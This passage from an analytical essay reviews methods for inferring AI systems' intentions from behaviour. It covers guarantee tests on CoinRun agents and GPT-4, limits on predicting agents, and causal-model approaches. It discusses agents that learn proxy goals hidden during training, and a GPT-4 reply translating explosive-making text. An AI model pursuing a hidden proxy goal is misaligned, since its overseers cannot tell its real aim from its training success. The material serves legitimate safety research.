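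An agent trained only on the default levels learned to run to the right-hand end, and ignored the coin when the experimenters moved it. A second agent, trained with the coin in many places, learned to collect it wherever it was. During the default training, nobody could tell from an agent's success which of the two goals it had learned.

Ward and colleagues treat placing a coin directly in front of the agent as a guarantee that the agent will get it. The first agent still runs to the end of the level, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The second agent no longer travels to the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

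They add that they can't check every minimal set in practice, but that the first agent's behaviour at least shows that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. This isn't quite right, because the test shows only that the agent had enough reason to travel without the coin. Suppose the coin and the end of the level are each worth 5 to an agent, and the journey subtracts 2. The coin alone would be reason enough to travel. Yet if the agent were guaranteed the coin, it would still travel, because the journey would be worth 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 and staying put would be worth 5. The first agent's indifference to coins placed elsewhere is better evidence that it didn't want them.

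### Four tests of GPT-4

Language models are harder to test because the experimenter usually has to tell them that an outcome is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prompt GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and record its reply. They then add text to the prompt saying that an outcome is guaranteed, and count the policy as changed if the new reply differs in meaning.

| Task | Outcome fixed by the added words | First reply | Reply after the change |
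|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack | An ambulance is on its way | Call for emergency help and don't self-treat | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
| Make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | Agrees that a banana is a good choice |
| Make the user say "banana" | The user says "apple" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | Keeps hinting at a banana |
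| Translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | Translates them | Refuses |

They read the first row as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help, and the second as evidence that it intended the user to say "banana". The third row is a control. Mentioning a fruit did not make GPT-4 stop hinting there, so its response in the second row was probably not just a reaction to a changed prompt.

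In a further test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey". It hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, then moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". Ward and colleagues regard this as a change of policy after GPT-4 had achieved an instrumental goal. But GPT-4 may have been following a single policy of getting the user to say "monkey" first and then "banana". A test closer to the definition would have the user mention monkeys in the opening message and check whether GPT-4 skips the first step.

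Taken at face value, the last row implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other ways to understand it:

- **The added words changed what GPT-4 believed.** It may not have recognised the French text as instructions for C-4 until the user named the explosive. It would then resemble Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and would not have intended to teach anyone to make C-4.
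- **The added words changed what GPT-4 was trying to do.** It may have understood the text all along, but given more weight to being helpful at first and more to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4. In that case, they say, it may have intended to instruct the user.

On either reading, the change in behaviour is not evidence of the intention. In the guarantee test, the agent's goals and its beliefs about how the world works must stay the same, and here one or the other has changed. We could check for this kind of error with another control, in which the user says he does *not* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 refuses then too, the difference came from the name of the explosive and not from the guarantee.

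The ambulance case has a similar weakness. An intervention would send an ambulance without implying anything else, but a user who says that one is coming has probably spoken to the emergency services. GPT-4 might approve of the aspirin partly because the user's statement suggests that a professional is now involved.

Ward and colleagues call these tests demonstrations. They print one dialogue for each prompt and don't report how often GPT-4 gives the same answers when asked again. The dialogues show how to apply the definition to a language model, but they are weak evidence about GPT-4's intentions and no evidence about later models' intentions.

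### Why records of behaviour are not enough

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that we often cannot work out the policy oracle from records of what a system has already done, even if the system is perfectly rational and we know what it is trying to maximise. This limit matters because the alternative, altering the environment, can be expensive or dangerous.

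In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how each treatment affects the patients it sees, which they call being *grounded* in that environment. We then use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the original patients had. We want to predict which treatment the system will choose for these new patients.

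The paper describes two models of the world the system might have learned. The table gives each treatment's success rate, calculated from the paper's equations.

| | Original patients, both models | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The models match on everything the system or an observer has seen. They differ only on how the other 60% of patients would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure, which nobody has observed. A system with the first model chooses treatment 1, and a system with the second chooses treatment 0.

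Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when we can rule out a choice. For two treatments that either succeed or fail, we can rule out the worse one if the following sum is greater than 1:

P(the patient has the new blood pressure and the better treatment succeeds) + P(the patient has the new blood pressure and the worse treatment fails)

Both probabilities come from the original patients. Only 40% of them had the new blood pressure, so the sum can't be more than 0.8. No record of these patients would therefore let us rule out either treatment. If 90% had had that blood pressure, the records could have been enough.

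Inferring intentions raises the same problem, because guaranteeing an outcome is a change of this kind. If the agent's actions have always affected the outcome, we may not be able to infer from records of those actions what the agent would do if the outcome no longer depended on it. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues show that if we tell a system only that something has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any decision.

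They also consider a system that has adopted a *proxy*, a goal that is correlated with the one we measure. The predictions become less precise as the link between the two goals weakens, and without any known link we can't use the records to predict how the system will act in the changed environment. The default CoinRun agent illustrates the danger, because reaching the end of the level was a perfect proxy for getting the coin until someone moved the coin.

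They say that a system "intends" to be fair if, in its own model of the world, changing a person's protected attribute, such as gender, would make no difference to the expected result. They prove that observers can never establish from behaviour alone whether a system meets this condition. However, the condition describes what the system believes about its decisions, not its reasons for making them, so a system could meet it without having made its decisions for the sake of fairness.

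### Measuring how well a policy serves an outcome

A different approach is to take a single event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and assess how far the agent's behaviour looks like an attempt to cause it. *Towards Responsible AI* applies this idea to *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent acts step by step and each action affects the probabilities of what happens next.

The method combines two measures. *Agency* is the extent to which the agent could influence whether the event happened. The *intention quotient* compares the agent's decisions with the best ones for bringing the event about. There is strong evidence of intention only if both are high.

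Suppose the most careful driving would have made a collision 5% likely, and deliberately pursuing the pedestrian would have made it 80% likely. The car had a great deal of influence over the outcome, so if its actual driving made a collision 74% likely, that looks suspicious. But if the road was so icy that the probability would have been between 40% and 45% whatever the car did, we can infer little about its intentions from its driving.

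If one recorded journey doesn't show whether the agent acted intentionally, the method generates similar scenarios and examines what the agent would do in them. Its developers report a case study in which it distinguished "intentional" traffic collisions from "accidental" ones.

The additional scenarios are needed because a policy can be the best way to cause an outcome that is only a side effect. Bob's fire destroys Alice's car whenever it is beside the garage, so no other policy would make its loss more likely. In that situation alone, he behaves exactly like someone who is trying to destroy her car. To tell the two apart, we have to separate the outcomes, for instance by supposing that Alice has parked across the street and Bob would need to light a second fire to destroy her car. Someone who wanted to destroy it would light that fire, but Bob would not.

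This approach gives a degree of evidence instead of a yes or no, so a small departure from the best policy doesn't reverse the verdict. But it is poorly suited to long shots. The plane's owner who plants a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding can barely influence whether the plane blows up, although he certainly intends it to. We therefore shouldn't treat a low score as evidence that the agent lacked the intention.

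### The world with and without the agent

The methods so far assume that we already know which system is the agent. In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) also try to detect whether an agent is present. They use two copies of a causal model with the same background conditions. One copy describes what would have happened without an intervention, and the other describes what did happen. The agent's action in the second copy depends on an outcome in the first.

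The weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room. If nobody controls the heater, its state has nothing to do with the weather. But if someone turns it on whenever the room would otherwise be cold, the heater will tend to be on in cold weather. An unexpected connection between the two is a sign that someone is controlling the heater. In a simulation with 10,000 data points, a standard statistical test found a clear connection when there was an agent and none when there wasn't.

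This inference relies on the right causal model, since we would see the same connection if the heater had an outdoor sensor that the model left out. Compagno and Zennaro also acknowledge that some agents can't be detected this way. An agent that acts at random creates no connection, and one that does exactly what would have happened anyway can't be detected at all.

Their second task is to discover what a known agent intends. In their simulated example, smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and the agent responds only to pleasure. When they set the lung damage to zero, the agent smokes as often as before. When they set the pleasure to zero, the proportion of agents who smoke falls from about 60% to none, according to their equations.

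One advantage over the theorem of Ward and colleagues is that the agent doesn't have to be rational. We only need a rule that connects its action to an outcome. But the rules in the simulations don't always describe someone pursuing a goal. If we set the smoker's pleasure to a high value instead of zero, the rule makes everyone smoke, even though they would have the pleasure without smoking. In the guarantee test, we would expect someone who smokes for pleasure to stop.

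The rule for the heater has a different flaw. It turns the heater on if the room would be cold without the agent and turns it off otherwise, even if the room would have been warm only because the heater was on. As a result, the room is cold a quarter of the time, as often as it would be with no agent. The rule would also keep the heater on if a broken window let out all the heat.

In both cases, the simulated agent responds to the level of an outcome, not to what its action would change. This shows that the outcome affects what the agent does, but not that the agent acts in order to produce it. If any dependence on an outcome were enough for intention, Kamm's host would intend his friends' indebtedness and Nora would intend the quiet house.

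Compagno and Zennaro criticise earlier models for treating an intention as another variable in the causal diagram, which creates a loop because the effect has to influence its own cause. They group the decision and utility variables of Ward and colleagues with this approach, but Ward and colleagues' models have no variable for intention and no loops. In these models, the agent chooses its policy by considering possible effects, and we infer its intention by comparing policies.

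### Can a system intend something without a model of the world?

*Model-free* reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. It produces a policy that gives an action for each situation but has no explicit way to predict what the action will do. Ashton and Franklin argue that such a system can still have intentions.

Ashton and Franklin adapt Duff's definition, which requires a desire, a belief and an action that results from them. If training rewards a system for some result, we can plausibly say that the system desires it. Training also makes actions that lead to the result more likely, which plays the part of a belief that they work. The trained system then acts as it does because of that training. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a test based on disappointment may be better for systems that also estimate how much reward to expect. This test would look for results whose absence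 would lower the system's estimate.

They compare model-free systems with people acting out of habit. People do most things without deliberating first, but philosophers often count habitual actions as intentional. However, this argument comes from the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who requires that the person either has a conscious intention to act or formed a relevant one in the past. Drivers change gear without thinking, but they once learned to do it on purpose. A model-free system may never have had a stage like that, so the comparison is weaker than it first seems.

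Ashton and Franklin conclude that we may be able to call such a system intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment. This suggests two ways to apply the guarantee test. We could guarantee the outcome to the finished system and see what it does, or guarantee it throughout training and see what the system learns to do.

The two versions of the test can disagree. If we guaranteed the default CoinRun agent the reward for the coin throughout its training, whatever it did, it would have no incentive to learn to cross the level. When applied to training, the test therefore implies that getting the coin was the aim. But the finished agent runs past a coin that the experimenters have moved. The reward explains why training produced this behaviour, not what the agent is now trying to do. We should test the finished system to predict what it will do after its release,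 and look at its training to find out what its developers were rewarding.

Others would say that talk of intention here is only "as if". Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates *as if* it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict how bears will respond to a changing climate, whether or not they hold that belief. Similarly, they use causal models to represent an AI system's decisions without claiming that the system contains such models.

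The behavioural definition has trouble excluding very simple devices. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the sun has already warmed the room, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. Compagno accepts that his method could describe a thermostat this way, and leaves it to researchers to decide whether something counts as an action.

We can draw a clearer line by testing more than one change. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would give up on the boiler and find a blanket. The thermostat responds to the temperature but not to whether its action makes a difference. On Kenton and colleagues' account, we should look for that second kind of response in an agent.

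A result by Richens and Everitt, which Ward and colleagues use to defend their tests of GPT-4, suggests that the two sides may be closer than they seem. It implies that a system whose behaviour is close to optimal under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, even if nobody built one in. So a system trained by "model-free" methods may still have learned such a model. If it adapts well when its actions stop working or stop being needed, we have good reason to credit it with something like beliefs about their effects. If it adapts only in situations like those in its training, talking as if it had intentions may still help us predict what it does there, but the equivalence theorem does not justify inferring its reasons from its behaviour anywhere else.
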